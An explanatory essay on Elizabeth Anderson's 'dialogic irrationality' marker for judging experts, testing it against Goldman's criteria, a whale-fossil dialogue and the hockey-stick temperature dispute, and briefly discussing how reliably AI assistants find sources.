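# Dialogic irrationality: how to judge a source who repeats refuted claims without answering critics

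## What the marker is and what problem it was meant to solve

Dialogic irrationality is the habit of repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson named it in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). She proposed it as a marker, or warning sign, that a source deserves less trust, and she thought people with no training in the subject could spot it.

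The marker was meant to help with a wider puzzle that philosophers call the novice/expert problem. Two apparent experts disagree, and a third person, the novice, has to decide which to believe without being able to check what either one says. Almost everyone, including experts in other fields, is a novice about almost everything.

Artificial intelligence is a current example. Journalists describe both Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as "godfathers" of the technology, but the two disagree about its dangers. Forlini (2026) reports LeCun's view in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, and CBS News reports Bengio's in *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Both men helped build the field, so a reader can't use their credentials to choose between them, and a reader who can't follow machine learning research has no direct way to tell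 which of them is right.

There are broadly two things such a reader could try. One is to judge the claim itself, which is first-order assessment. The other is to judge how far the person who makes the claim deserves trust, which is second-order assessment. Judging the claim is hardly an option, as Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, points out: settling a dispute between specialists takes a large share of the specialists' own training, and nobody can acquire that in more than a few fields. So philosophers have looked for signs of reliability in the experts instead. (Levy himself thinks that these signs fail novices in exactly the disputes where they need help most.)

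### Goldman on watching experts argue

Later writers use the version of the problem that Alvin Goldman set out in *Experts* (2001). He was answering fellow philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on an expert as necessarily blind. Goldman asked whether novices could have any reason to trust one expert over another while remaining novices. He assumed that they lacked the time, money or ability to learn the field before they had to decide.

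This rules out the method scientists use to judge each other. A chemist can judge another chemist partly by how often the other's views match her own, because she has some reason to trust her own views. A novice has no views on the subject, or none firm enough to settle anything. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two witnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a novice can make similar checks on people whose claims rest on study and reasoning.

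He lists five kinds of evidence that might serve:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- the agreement of other experts
- appraisals of the experts' competence by third parties, including academic degrees
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Anderson's marker closely resembles the evidence from arguments. A novice can use that evidence only after seeing the arguments, and novices often don't see them. An expert may state a conclusion without arguing for it, or defend it at length in a journal the novice never reads, leaving the novice with only a newspaper's short version. In the best case, the novice watches a full debate or reads a detailed account of one.

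Goldman separates esoteric statements, which belong to the field of expertise and whose truth the novice cannot check, from exoteric statements, which the novice can check. Expert arguments consist largely of esoteric statements. Some use technical vocabulary that the novice does not understand, while others are intelligible but the novice still cannot verify them. Even a novice who accepted all of an expert's evidence would be poorly placed to judge how strongly it supports the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about.

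A statement can move from one category to the other. Goldman's example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. This was esoteric for ordinary people in 2000, who could only have guessed whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check it by looking up. A track record can help novices in the same way, because they can later see that an expert was repeatedly right about things they could not check at the time. But nobody can settle a dispute about a future catastrophe this way in time to be useful, which is one reason to want a sign that novices can find in the argument today.

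Goldman then distinguishes two ways in which hearing an argument might justify a listener in believing its conclusion. In direct argumentative justification, the listener becomes justified in believing the conclusion by becoming justified in believing the premises and in thinking that they strongly support it. Novices rarely achieve this. In indirect argumentative justification, the listener infers from how the experts argue that one of them has more expertise, and therefore that her conclusion is probably the correct one. The step from performance to expertise is an inference to the best explanation, since the most likely reason that one expert coped so much better than the other is that she knows more. The novice gains a reason to think that the expert has good reasons for the conclusion, but doesn't acquire those reasons.

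Goldman calls this performance dialectical superiority. Whenever expert B offers evidence, expert A presents an apparent rebuttal, but B never manages one when A offers evidence. The novice cannot tell whether A's rebuttals are sound, so Goldman calls them "ostensible". Still, A is doing better in a formal sense, and Goldman thinks a novice may reasonably take this as a sign that A has more information about the question, a better method of handling it, or both.

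He says that the sign is not conclusive, and that he does not mean mere skill in debate. Quick and smooth answers might also suggest that an expert has met the objections before and thought them through. But he considers this a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can answer smoothly without knowing the subject. In a footnote he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide wherever people can be paid well for it, as they can in adversarial courts.

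### Anderson's proposal

Anderson came to the problem ten years later from political philosophy. She does not list Goldman's paper among her references, though Levy treats her marker and Goldman's dialectical superiority as one criterion. Much public policy depends on technical science that most citizens cannot judge, and she asks how such policy can keep both its scientific basis and its democratic legitimacy. Climate change is her test case. She answers that people mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and that they can do this well. She designed her criteria to be usable by anyone with a high school education who can search the web, even without access to scholarly work beyond what is posted there.

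According to Anderson, judging whether a source is trustworthy requires assessing their expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. Expertise concerns whether the person is in a position to know. She ranks it from laypeople, through scientists with doctorates in other fields, up to active researchers in the field and finally its leaders. Honesty concerns whether the person says what they believe and avoids misleading others by selective reporting. Conflicts of interest, faked data, cherry-picked statistics and persistently misrepresenting what opponents say all count against a source's honesty. Epistemic responsibility concerns whether the person responds to the evidence and arguments that others raise against their beliefs.

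Anderson needs the assessment of responsibility because a researcher can do well on expertise and honesty but have stopped reconsidering her views years ago. A novice cannot check whether the researcher's experiments support her conclusions, but can see whether she holds herself accountable to the other people investigating the question. Anderson therefore uses that accountability to judge responsibility.

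Anderson describes two kinds of people who fail. The dogmatic persist in their claims while ignoring counterevidence and counterarguments from others with relevant expertise. She distrusts them because there is no reason to believe that their claims rest on a rational assessment of the evidence. The arrogant say that others should believe their claims on their say-so, and refuse to account for them. She distrusts them because there is positive reason to believe that they are claiming an authority they have no right to.

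Her argument rests mostly on her point about dogmatists. A novice who takes an expert's word assumes that the expert has looked at the evidence, including the evidence that seems bad for her view, and that the view held up. Then a competent critic presents evidence of that kind, and the expert carries on without responding. She may have weighed the objection in private and found it worthless, but the novice can't tell this apart from never having weighed it, and so can no longer assume that she considers the evidence against her view.

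The novice has lost only a reason to believe the claim on this expert's word. A dogmatist can still be right, either by luck or because they reached a sound view before they stopped considering objections. A novice who concluded that the opposite must be true would be drawing a first-order conclusion from second-order evidence.

Anderson names four signs of epistemic irresponsibility: evading peer review, dialogic irrationality, advancing crackpot theories in other domains (such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS), and voluntarily associating with crackpots, for instance by publishing their work. She defines dialogic irrationality as "continuing to repeat claims after they have been publicly refuted by others", and adds the condition "without responding to the refutations".

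Under this definition, a person must keep making the claim, so someone who falls silent after a refutation or quietly drops the point does not qualify. The refutation must be public, which gives a novice some chance of finding it. Admitting the error presumably counts as a response, and so does giving up part of the claim. Anderson mentions critics with relevant expertise when describing dogmatists, but the definition refers only to "others". It seems fair to read the same restriction into the definition, since otherwise any heckler could put a scientist under suspicion.

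The word "refuted" is awkward because it implies that the argument against a claim succeeded, and novices, by definition, can't tell whether an argument against a technical claim succeeds.

### The whale fossils

Anderson illustrates the marker with a short dialogue between a paleontologist and someone who rejects evolution, whom she calls the denialist. She presents the exchange as a common pattern of argument.

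The denialist begins by claiming that there are no transitional fossils between one species and another. One good example would refute this claim.

The paleontologist offers the whale fossils, a line that starts with *Sinonyx*, a four-legged hoofed animal, and runs through *Pakicetus*, *Ambulocetus*, *Rodhocetus*, *Basilosaurus* and *Dorudon* to modern toothed whales. The hind limbs gradually disappear, the nostrils move from the front of the head to the top and form a blowhole, and other features of modern whales, such as their teeth, develop.

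The denialist then repeats the opening sentence word for word. In Anderson's text the only difference is an exclamation mark.

A novice cannot check an esoteric claim, such as where the nostrils of *Rodhocetus* were. But the novice can see that the denialist said there were no examples, that the paleontologist gave one, and that the denialist's next remark has nothing to do with it. This is enough to recognize that the remark, in Anderson's words, "does not even have the form of a rational response".

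This example is easier to judge than most disputes between experts. Because the denialist said that there were *no* transitional fossils, anyone can see that the paleontologist's evidence would refute the claim if it is good. As Goldman observed, experts often disagree about how much the evidence supports the conclusion, and then a novice may struggle to say even what a proper answer would look like.

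Anderson next changes the denialist's last turn. The denialist now says that *Ambulocetus* and *Rodhocetus* cannot be transitional fossils to modern whales because they are reptiles. Both were in fact mammals, but the denialist has addressed two of the fossils in the paleontologist's example and given a reason that would rule them out as transitional if it were true. The reply has the form of a rational response, though not the content, and Anderson accepts that one cannot fault the denialist for dialogic irrationality in this case.

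This result is correct for the marker as Anderson designed it, but slightly uncomfortable. A novice who knows no zoology sees a specific technical objection to a specific technical claim and has no obvious grounds for rejecting it, so one false sentence is enough for the denialist to avoid being judged dialogically irrational. A close reader might notice that the reply addresses only two of the six fossils and says nothing about *Pakicetus*, *Basilosaurus* and the others. Anderson does not discuss whether a partial answer is good enough, though her verdict implies that it is.

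Suppose the paleontologist then explains how the bones show that these animals were mammals, and the denialist keeps calling them reptiles without responding to the explanation. The marker now applies to the new claim. The denialist can avoid it only by giving a new reply to each criticism, though an inventive person could do that for a long time.

Goldman's measure also gives different results for the two versions. When the denialist merely repeats the claim, the paleontologist is plainly ahead. When the denialist brings up reptiles, each side has offered an ostensible rebuttal, and the paleontologist must reply again to regain the lead, despite having been right all along.

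### Where there has been no dialogue

Anderson asks whether scientists must respond to every alternative theory to count as rational, and thinks not. She says they spend a lot of time refuting theories well outside the consensus, but one cannot always be sure that a particular alternative has caught their attention. She therefore restricts the marker to cases where one can verify that the two sides have engaged in a dialogue.

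The whale exchange meets this condition because two people are talking to each other. Two articles in different magazines do not meet it merely because one contradicts the other. A novice applying the marker to the articles would first have to find a connection between them, such as a citation, a reply or a debate between the writers. Without this condition, the marker would also count against famous people, who attract more critics than they can read.

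A novice can apply the marker only if someone has left a record that the novice can follow. Michael Fuerstein, who commented on an early version of the paper, objected that not all scientific claims are as clear-cut as global warming. On supply-side economics, for example, a similar web search turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of what economists agree on. Anderson replied that this is evidence of a democratic deficit, and that knowledgeable citizens should be providing sources that laypeople can understand. She may well be right about what they should do, but that is little help to a novice who has to decide before those sources exist.

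### Three questions in one

Comparing the versions of the whale dialogue makes it easier to see that the marker runs three questions together:

1. Was there an answer?
2. Did it address the objection?
3. Was it right?

A denialist who repeats the claim gives no answer, while one who says that the fossils are reptiles addresses the objection but is wrong. An answer can also fail to address the objection. Suppose the denialist had said that forgers have fooled fossil hunters before. This doesn't repeat the claim, and it might be true, but it has no bearing on the whales unless the denialist adds that these fossils are forgeries. A novice who checked only whether the paleontologist got a reply wouldn't notice that it was irrelevant.

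Anderson's definition does not separate these questions. The phrase about responding to the refutations covers both whether the source answered and whether the answer addressed the objection, and it doesn't specify how relevant an answer has to be. The word "refuted" also brings in the question of who was right. If the paleontologist really did refute the claim, no defence of it can be correct, which settles the question before the novice has looked at any reply. The novice can't settle that question, but can establish that someone made a *purported* refutation, meaning an argument offered as a refutation whether or not it succeeds, and that the source did not answer it.

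This seems to be what Anderson has in mind in practice, since she says people can assess a dialogue without judging for themselves whether the responses are sound. So the test she describes is weaker than her definition, and it is the one novices can use.

Thomas Grundmann's doubts, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, rest on a similar problem. He treats signs of irresponsibility like Anderson's as negative indicators. Finding one is a reason not to follow a putative expert, but finding none does not make it likely that the person is an expert, because someone can be honest and impartial and know nothing about the subject. Dialectical competence of Goldman's sort would have to work as a positive indicator, and Grundmann is sceptical that it can. A quack might answer objections as well as a real expert, or better, and it is doubtful that anyone who is not already an expert could tell whether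 the answers are correct.

Anderson's marker does better here than Goldman's measure. A novice who uses it trusts people less for having no answer, but doesn't trust them more for having one, so a glib quack who answers critics only avoids losing trust. Finding out whether there was an answer mostly takes patience. Judging whether it addressed the objection takes some understanding of the objection, which is easy enough with the whales but much harder with, say, a dispute over the statistics of a drug trial. The novice has to leave open whether the answer was right.

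## Reconstructing the exchange: what was claimed, answered and repeated

A novice who wants to apply the marker first has to find out who said what, and when. In Anderson's whale dialogue the claim, the answer and the repetition follow one another directly. Real disputes run for years through journals, blogs and interviews, so the novice has to put the dialogue together. This takes five steps:

1. Write down the claim in the source's own words.
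2. Find the strongest purported refutation by someone with relevant expertise.
3. Date both.
4. Find a later occasion on which the source repeated the claim.
5. Search for a reply anywhere the source might have put one, including footnotes, FAQ pages, interviews and replies by colleagues.

The source's exact words matter because opponents often restate a claim in a stronger form, and the source doesn't have to defend a claim they never made. It also matters whether the source answered the strongest criticism, since almost anyone well known has ignored some weak ones. Novices can't rank criticisms by merit, but they can start with the one other experts keep citing.

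The search for a reply usually takes longest. A single reply that addresses an objection, wherever it appears, shows that the source did not ignore that objection. If no reply turns up, the evidence that the source ignored the objection is only as strong as the search was thorough.

### Choices along the way

People rarely repeat themselves word for word, so the novice has to decide whether a reworded claim is still the same claim. A reasonable test is whether the criticism, if sound, would also count against the new wording. If it would, the source has repeated the claim. If the source has narrowed the claim so that the criticism no longer applies, she has given up part of the original claim, which is a kind of response even if she doesn't announce it.

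The novice also needs to work out whether the source knew about the criticism. A citation, a joint debate or a published reply to the same critic on another point shows that it did. Without any of these, the novice has to guess, and should consider how prominent the criticism was and how much mail the source gets.

How long to wait for an answer depends on where the two sides are arguing. Someone who posts every day has had a fair chance to answer after a few weeks, but an answer in a journal can take most of a year to appear. If a source repeats a claim the morning after the criticism came out, that is very little evidence that they are ignoring it.

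A colleague's answer is harder to classify. It shows that the claim has a defence, which is useful to a novice who mainly wants to know about the claim, but not that the source has considered the objection, which is what Anderson's marker is about. If the source links to the answer or endorses it, it seems fair to count it as her own; otherwise it counts more for the claim than for her.

### Two tools from argumentation theory

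In *Fallacies* (1970), the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed keeping a commitment store for each speaker in a dialogue, a running list of the statements that the speaker must defend or withdraw. Asserting a statement adds it to the list, and retracting it removes it. The list records a speaker's commitments, which may differ from what the speaker believes.

For a novice, this means keeping a separate column for each person. When a critic objects to a statement, the novice marks it as challenged. The mark stays until the source defends or withdraws the statement, even if the source repeats it. Separate columns keep the novice from blaming one person for another's repetitions, which is an easy mistake when both belong to the same camp.

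In some versions of Hamblin's system, a hearer who doesn't object to a statement becomes committed to it. That rule may suit two people talking in a room, but it would be absurd in a public dispute, because it would commit a scientist to every claim in any letter she hadn't answered.

The Dutch theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded pragma-dialectics, wrote ten rules for discussions meant to resolve a difference of opinion. According to *Why Study The Overlap Between “Ought” And “Is” Anyways?* (2010), they regard any violation as an obstacle to resolving the difference. Two of the rules bear directly on the marker. The Obligation to Defend Rule requires people who put forward a standpoint to defend it when asked. The Concluding Rule requires them to withdraw the standpoint if the defence fails, and requires the critic to withdraw the doubts if it succeeds.

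A novice can often see whether someone has met the obligation to defend. The Concluding Rule is less helpful, because it applies only once the defence has failed or succeeded, and the novice usually can't tell which. But the rule also places obligations on critics. A critic who keeps making an objection after a good answer is doing what the marker is meant to detect.

### A threshold of twenty

The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, which rates false claims on a scale of up to four "Pinocchios", added a "Bottomless Pinocchio" in 2018 for false claims that politicians keep repeating. To qualify, a claim must have earned three or four Pinocchios and the politician must have repeated it at least 20 times. The Post chose 20 because by then "there can be no question the politician is aware" that the claim is wrong, according to the explanation quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*.

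The number of repetitions is used in place of evidence that the speaker knows the claim is false. By the end of Donald Trump's first term, 56 of his claims had qualified for the Washington Post's "Bottomless Pinocchio" rating, and the Post later gave the rating to Joe Biden too, according to Mediaite's *Biden Earns 'Bottomless Pinocchio' from Washington Post*.

This differs from Anderson's marker in two ways. First, the fact-checkers decide for themselves that the claim is false, a first-order assessment that most novices can't make on technical subjects. Second, a politician who argued back all 20 times would still meet the threshold, but under Anderson's definition they would not qualify if their arguments addressed the objection.

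The number also suits people who give speeches most days. A researcher who publishes on a topic twice a year would need a decade to reach it. For researchers, one or two clear repetitions after they demonstrably knew of the criticism seem a better threshold.

Counting also takes a lot of work. The Post's team tried to log every false or misleading statement of Trump's term and recorded 30,573 in a database of about 5 million words. Glenn Kessler, who ran the column, told Poynter (2024) that the work was "exhausting", and the Post has since limited such projects to a president's first 100 days. A novice with a spare evening needs a narrower target, preferably one claim by one person.

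### The hockey stick: Anderson's account

Anderson's main example of the marker is a dispute about past temperatures. Reliable, widespread thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years, so scientists estimate earlier temperatures from proxies such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes combined many proxies into a single temperature curve for the Northern Hemisphere. It was roughly flat for centuries and then rose steeply in the twentieth century, like a hockey stick lying with its blade pointing up.

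Anderson took her account from Wikipedia in April 2010. As she tells it, the "denialists" Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick published a critique of the 1998 paper in 2003. The National Academy of Sciences investigated, found errors and confirmed the substance of the results. One of the original authors corrected the errors and published new work using better data, and other scientists reached the same result by other methods. Yet denialists continue to allege fraud in the 1998 paper "as if nothing has happened since". She adds that they do not publish their criticisms in peer-reviewed journals or revise their conclusions.

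Putting the exchange in order of date already causes trouble for this account:

- **1998–1999:** Mann, Bradley and Hughes publish the reconstruction, first for six centuries and then for ten.
- **2003:** McIntyre and McKitrick, in *Corrections to the Mann et. al. (1998) Proxy Data Base*, allege errors in the data and in the calculations.
- **2004:** Mann's team publishes a correction. Philip Jones and Mann publish the newer work that Anderson cites.
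- **February 2005:** McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, set out their statistical criticisms in *Geophysical Research Letters*, a peer-reviewed journal.
- **October 2005:** The same journal prints comments on that paper by other scientists, with replies from McIntyre and McKitrick.
- **June 2006:** The Academy's panel publishes its report.
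- **February 2009:** McIntyre and McKitrick criticize a newer reconstruction by Mann's group, and Mann, Bradley and Hughes reply.

The new work by Jones and Mann came out two years before the panel reported, so it can't have been a response to the panel's findings. It also came out before the 2005 paper. Anderson doesn't mention that paper, which is a counterexample to her statement about peer-reviewed journals.

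Her evidence of repetition is thin as well. In a note she cites a report by the minority staff of a US Senate committee, issued under Senator James Inhofe, and describes it as an archive of criticisms "to which accusations are only added and not removed when refuted". She doesn't cite a specific passage. More importantly, the report is by the Senate staff, not McIntyre and McKitrick. Hamblin records each speaker's commitments separately, so a claim of fraud by the staff can't be attributed to the two critics unless they made it too. In their 2005 journal articles, they argue about statistics and data and don't allege fraud.

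The charge might still hold against the Senate staff if someone found the passage and the answer that the staff ignored. Whether it holds against McIntyre and McKitrick depends on what they claimed.

### The critics' claims, one at a time

Their best-supported claim is that the 1998 method was biased. Mann's team used principal component analysis, a technique that condenses many series of numbers into a few patterns and ranks them by how much variation they account for. The usual first step is to subtract from each series its average over the whole period, here 1400 to 1980. Mann's team subtracted the 1902 to 1980 average instead. A series whose twentieth-century values differ from its earlier ones then appears to vary a great deal, so the technique gives it extra weight.

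To test the effect, McIntyre and McKitrick ran the method on 10,000 sets of 70 random series. The series had no trend and were as persistent from year to year as real tree-ring data. The leading pattern was shaped like a hockey stick more than 99% of the time, compared with about 15% with the usual averaging.

Mann rejected the related claim that the hockey-stick shape of the whole temperature reconstruction is an artefact of the averaging in *On Yet Another False Claim by McIntyre and McKitrick*, a blog post signed mike (2005). The two critics later denied having said this without qualification, although they did call the bias the "Artificial Hockey Stick" effect, which readers could easily take as the stronger claim.

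In *Comment on “Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance”*, Huybers (2005) used his own simulations to confirm the weaker claim, that the method is biased. The Academy's panel agreed in the National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) that the method "tends to bias the shape of the reconstructions". Since nobody had refuted the claim, McIntyre and McKitrick could keep repeating it.

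There is more disagreement about whether the bias mattered. Huybers, an earth scientist, argued that the critics had exaggerated it by comparing Mann's calculation with an unsuitable alternative. On an index where 1 or more counts as a hockey stick, the leading pattern scored 1.6 with Mann's method, 0.3 with the critics' version and 0.8 with Huybers's preferred version, which also scales all the tree-ring series to the same variability.

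McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Reply to comment by Huybers*, answered point by point. They said that the textbooks Huybers cited did not support rescaling data already in common units, and that he had justified the rescaling largely by two unusual series out of 70. They called the remaining differences "trifling", which understates the gap between 0.3 and 0.8, although neither figure reaches the threshold. A novice can see that the reply addresses the objection, even without being able to judge the textbooks. The reply took five months to go from submission to print, so critics may wait months for a published answer even when a source isn't avoiding them.

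Hans von Storch and Eduardo Zorita accepted that the bias existed but built a simulated example in which it did no harm. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005), in *Reply to comment by von Storch and Zorita*, said they had claimed harm only for the 1998 study, not for every situation. They argued that the simulated proxies tracked temperature far better than the real ones. They also ran a new test in which they removed, one at a time, the bristlecone pine sites that dominated the leading pattern. The hockey-stick index stayed above 1.4 until only three of the 16 sites were left.

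The panel mostly disagreed with them on this question, finding that the method did not seem to "unduly influence" reconstructions of hemispheric temperature, because reconstructions made without principal component analysis looked much the same. In a passage quoted in Hot Topic's *Hit somebody! (The hockey song)*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change cited work by Eugene Wahl and Caspar Ammann that put the effect on the final curve at about 0.05°C.

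This is the most serious purported refutation in the record. The critics answered that the other reconstructions also relied on bristlecone pines, whose growth may have increased for reasons unrelated to temperature, such as extra carbon dioxide. McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) suggested in *Reply to Ammann and Wahl*, a manuscript on McIntyre's website, that dropping principal components could be a "backdoor insertion of bristlecones". They may be wrong, but they did reply to the objection, so the marker does not apply.

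The panel partly agreed with them about the dependence, finding that the 1999 reconstruction was "strongly dependent" on data from the Great Basin in the western United States for the period before the sixteenth century. McIntyre's blog, Climate Audit, responded on the day the panel reported. *NAS Panel Report* (2006) acknowledges the partial agreement but complains that the panel promised to examine the criticism of the bristlecone data and never did.

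### Was the result significant?

The remaining claim was that the fifteenth-century part of the reconstruction was statistically insignificant. Mann's team had tested it with a statistic called the reduction of error,

RE = 1 − Σ(y − x)² / Σy²,

where y is the measured temperature in each year, relative to a baseline average, and x is the reconstructed one. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the baseline every year scores 0. To see whether a score is impressive, researchers find the score that random data exceed only 1% of the time. Mann's team put this benchmark at 0 and reported a score of 0.51, which is comfortably above it. McIntyre and McKitrick put the benchmark at 0.59, which the reconstruction fails to reach. They added that another common statistic, the squared correlation, was close to zero.

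Huybers found that they had failed to adjust the random series to vary as much as the real temperatures did. When he made the adjustment, the benchmark fell back to 0. In their reply they conceded that this was right for a single simulated series, but Mann's method had combined 22. They simulated a network of 22 series, made Huybers's adjustment, and got a benchmark of 0.54. The reconstruction still fell short of the benchmark, though by much less than before.

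Here they accepted part of a criticism, redid the work and published a revised number, which is close to the opposite of what Anderson describes. Their claim of insignificance might still be mistaken. The panel said only that some of their criticisms of the testing were more relevant than others, and that together these criticisms supported its own finding that published reconstructions had understated their uncertainties.

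The critics also made Anderson's accusation against their own opponents. In their manuscript reply, they complained that Ammann and Wahl had repeated Huybers's two arguments "almost verbatim" without discussing the published answer to him. This is the critics' description of an opponent's text, and a novice should read that text before accepting it. If the description is accurate, Ammann and Wahl left a known reply unanswered, though this isn't quite dialogic irrationality, since they were taking up someone else's argument and not repeating their own.

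The accusation came back in 2009, after *Proxy inconsistency and other problems in millennial paleoclimate reconstructions* (McIntyre and McKitrick, 2009) criticized a newer study by Mann's group. Mann, Bradley and Hughes replied that McIntyre and McKitrick "ignore subsequent findings" on strip-bark trees, which include the disputed bristlecones, and cited a 2007 article by Wahl and Ammann. Their reply is reproduced in the comments under a post by McIntyre (2009).

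This is the best candidate for a real instance of the marker against McIntyre and McKitrick, but Anderson doesn't use it. To test it, we would need to find what the pair had said about that article by 2009. Their manuscript reply quotes a result from an earlier version, so they had certainly engaged with that version. "Ignore" therefore looks too strong for the whole exchange, though it may be fair for one letter. A commenter under McIntyre's post attacked the article, but that doesn't count as a reply from McIntyre and McKitrick.

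### What the panel confirmed

Anderson's summary, that the panel confirmed the substance of the results, is also too simple. The panel had high confidence that the late twentieth century was warmer than any comparable period in the previous 400 years, but called the same claim about the previous thousand years only "plausible". It had even less confidence in the original claim that the 1990s were likely the warmest decade, and 1998 the warmest year, of the millennium.

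Even full confirmation of the curve would not have refuted most of what McIntyre and McKitrick said, because they were attacking an argument for it, and a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it is bad. Later studies that reach the same curve by other methods support the curve but do not fix the 1998 calculation. McIntyre and McKitrick told Huybers that they took no position on which statistic researchers should use instead, and that whoever proposes a proxy must show that it works.

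So Anderson's charge fails against these two critics on the claims about bias, its effect and statistical significance, because each time they were either right or gave a reply that addressed the objection. The record doesn't settle whether the charge holds on bristlecones. Anderson could still have rated the two critics lower on expertise, since one gave his affiliation as an exploration company and the other as an economics department. None of this helps the case against human-caused warming, because the panel called the reconstruction only one of many independent lines of research supporting it.

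### How far to search

Anderson's mistake seems to come largely from the search she recommends. She counts information as readily accessible if it is among the top few results of a basic Google search, or if one of those results links to it prominently, and she thinks it unfair to ask the public to search further. Such a search is a reasonable way to find out whether climate scientists agree, since the answer appears in academies' statements and large surveys, but it is a poor way to establish that someone never replied. An encyclopedia article can leave out a reply for lack of space, and its readers can't tell that anything is missing.

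Looking only on one side's website is no better. In October 2005 RealClimate's *Hockey sticks* (2005), a post on a blog run by climate scientists, scored the journal exchange as two to nil against McIntyre and McKitrick. The first commenter asked where the pair's replies were. One of the blog's scientists apologized and said he could find only versions that required a subscription. More than a month earlier, McIntyre had linked to a free copy of the reply to Huybers in Climate Audit's *Reply to Huybers #1* (2005). A novice should therefore always check the accused person's own website, however little they trust it. Replies are most likely to be there, although the site is a bad place to learn who won.

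Many people would now give this job to an AI assistant, which can read far more than the first few results, but assistants handled sources poorly in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess about 3,000 answers to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing faults in 31%. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles from excerpts. The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong.

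Companies have since replaced the models tested in both studies, probably with better ones. The studies also concerned news, which is easier to trace than a reply in the back pages of a journal. The safest way to use an assistant is to ask it where a reply might be and then open the page. If it says there is no reply, the novice has learned little more than Anderson did from Wikipedia.

Disputes about AI raise a further problem because the companies that make the assistants have a stake in the outcome. Public alarm could lead to regulation that costs these companies money, and some of their executives take part in the argument. Anderson counts a conflict of interest against a human source's honesty, and it would be odd to exempt a company's product. A novice can reduce the problem by reading both sides' replies in the original and by putting the same question to assistants from competing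 companies, although those companies share some interests.

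## Telling a refuted argument from one that was only dismissed

Anderson's marker applies only after someone has refuted a claim, and people use the word "refute" loosely. In *Neutralizing Success-Words*, the Australian philosopher David Stove complained about journalists who write that a minister "refuted" an allegation when the minister only denied it. Stove calls "refute" a success-word because refuting an allegation requires showing that it is false, while denying it does not.

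People now commonly use "refute" loosely to mean "deny." According to the usage note in the American Heritage Dictionary's *refute* entry, critics have objected to this use since the early 1900s. Yet in 2017, 58% of the dictionary's panel of writers and scholars accepted a sentence in which a senator "categorically refuted" charges but declined to go into details. So a novice who reads in a headline that someone has refuted a claim can't tell whether anyone gave an argument.

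Argumentation theorists use "refutation" in its strict sense. Walton (2009), in *Objections, Rebuttals and Refutations*, defines a rebuttal as an argument meant to show that an earlier argument is doubtful or unacceptable, and a refutation as a rebuttal that succeeds. A person has to give up an argument that has been refuted, but not necessarily one that has only been rebutted.

### The dilemma in the definition

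If "refuted" is meant in the strict sense, novices can't identify dialogic irrationality without judging the arguments themselves, which the marker was supposed to make unnecessary. Levy makes this complaint about the whole family of criteria that philosophers have offered to novices.

Requiring only a purported refutation avoids this problem, but then almost anyone with a persistent critic counts as dialogically irrational. A critic with enough free time can publish a new objection every week, and a source who eventually stops replying but keeps stating her view will fit the definition, even if every objection was bad. A hostile critic could deliberately put a source in this position.

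The weakened marker is also too easy to satisfy, because any reply with the right form counts, as when the denialist called the whale fossils reptiles. It would therefore flag some careful people who are short of time and miss some careless people who are good at talking.

A novice could let other experts decide whether the criticism succeeded. This works in the whale example, because biologists overwhelmingly accept the fossil evidence. But a novice who knows that the experts agree already has better evidence about the claim than the marker could provide, and needs the exchange only to decide how far to trust this source on other questions. When the experts are divided, they can't settle the question for the novice.

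Another option is to use the marker only when the novice can see for himself that the refutation succeeded. Suppose a source says that nobody has ever run a trial of a certain drug, and a critic produces one. If the source then repeats the claim, the novice needs hardly any expertise to object. The marker is strongest in such cases, but they are a small part of most technical disputes because experts argue largely in esoteric statements.

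A third way out is me­ant for ordinary use: ask whether the criticism called for an answer, and leave open whether it succeeded.

A criticism calls for a reply if the critic has relevant expertise and gives a reason that would, if true, count against the claim or the argument for it. The novice can then ask whether the reply would, if true, count against the criticism. People can often answer both questions without knowing whether the reasons given are true. For example, a reader who knows no zoology can see that it would matter if *Ambulocetus* were a reptile.

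This version has weaknesses too. A persistent expert can still wear a source down, although giving a new and relevant reason every week is harder than heckling. A fluent source can still pass. It also lets the novice conclude only that a source left a relevant criticism unanswered, not that anyone proved the source wrong.

### Kinds of negative response

To use the marker in this form, a novice has to distinguish responses that give a relevant reason from dismissals, which don't. Theorists haven't agreed on a list of the ways to respond. Walton reports that Trudy Govier sorts objections into five types by their target, while Erik Krabbe lists seven critical reactions, from a request for clarification to a personal attack.

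Suppose a doctor says that a herbal tea prevents migraines. Her argument is that 50 patients drank it for a month and had fewer attacks than in the month before. People might respond in any of these ways:

| Response | Example | Does it bear on the truth of the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting evidence | "In a trial of 400 people, those who drank the tea had as many migraines as those who drank a placebo." | Yes |
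| Counterexample | "My sister drank it every day and still had migraines." | Only if the doctor said that the tea works for everyone |
| Attack on a premise | "Only 20 of the 50 had fewer attacks." | It bears on the argument |
| Undercutting | "Patients join these studies when their attacks are at their worst, so most would have improved anyway." | It bears on the argument |
| Demand for evidence | "Where can I see the patients' records?" | No, but the answer might |
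| Attack on motive or origin | "You own the company that sells the tea." | No, but it affects how far to take the doctor's word |
| Ridicule | "Does it cure baldness too?" | No |
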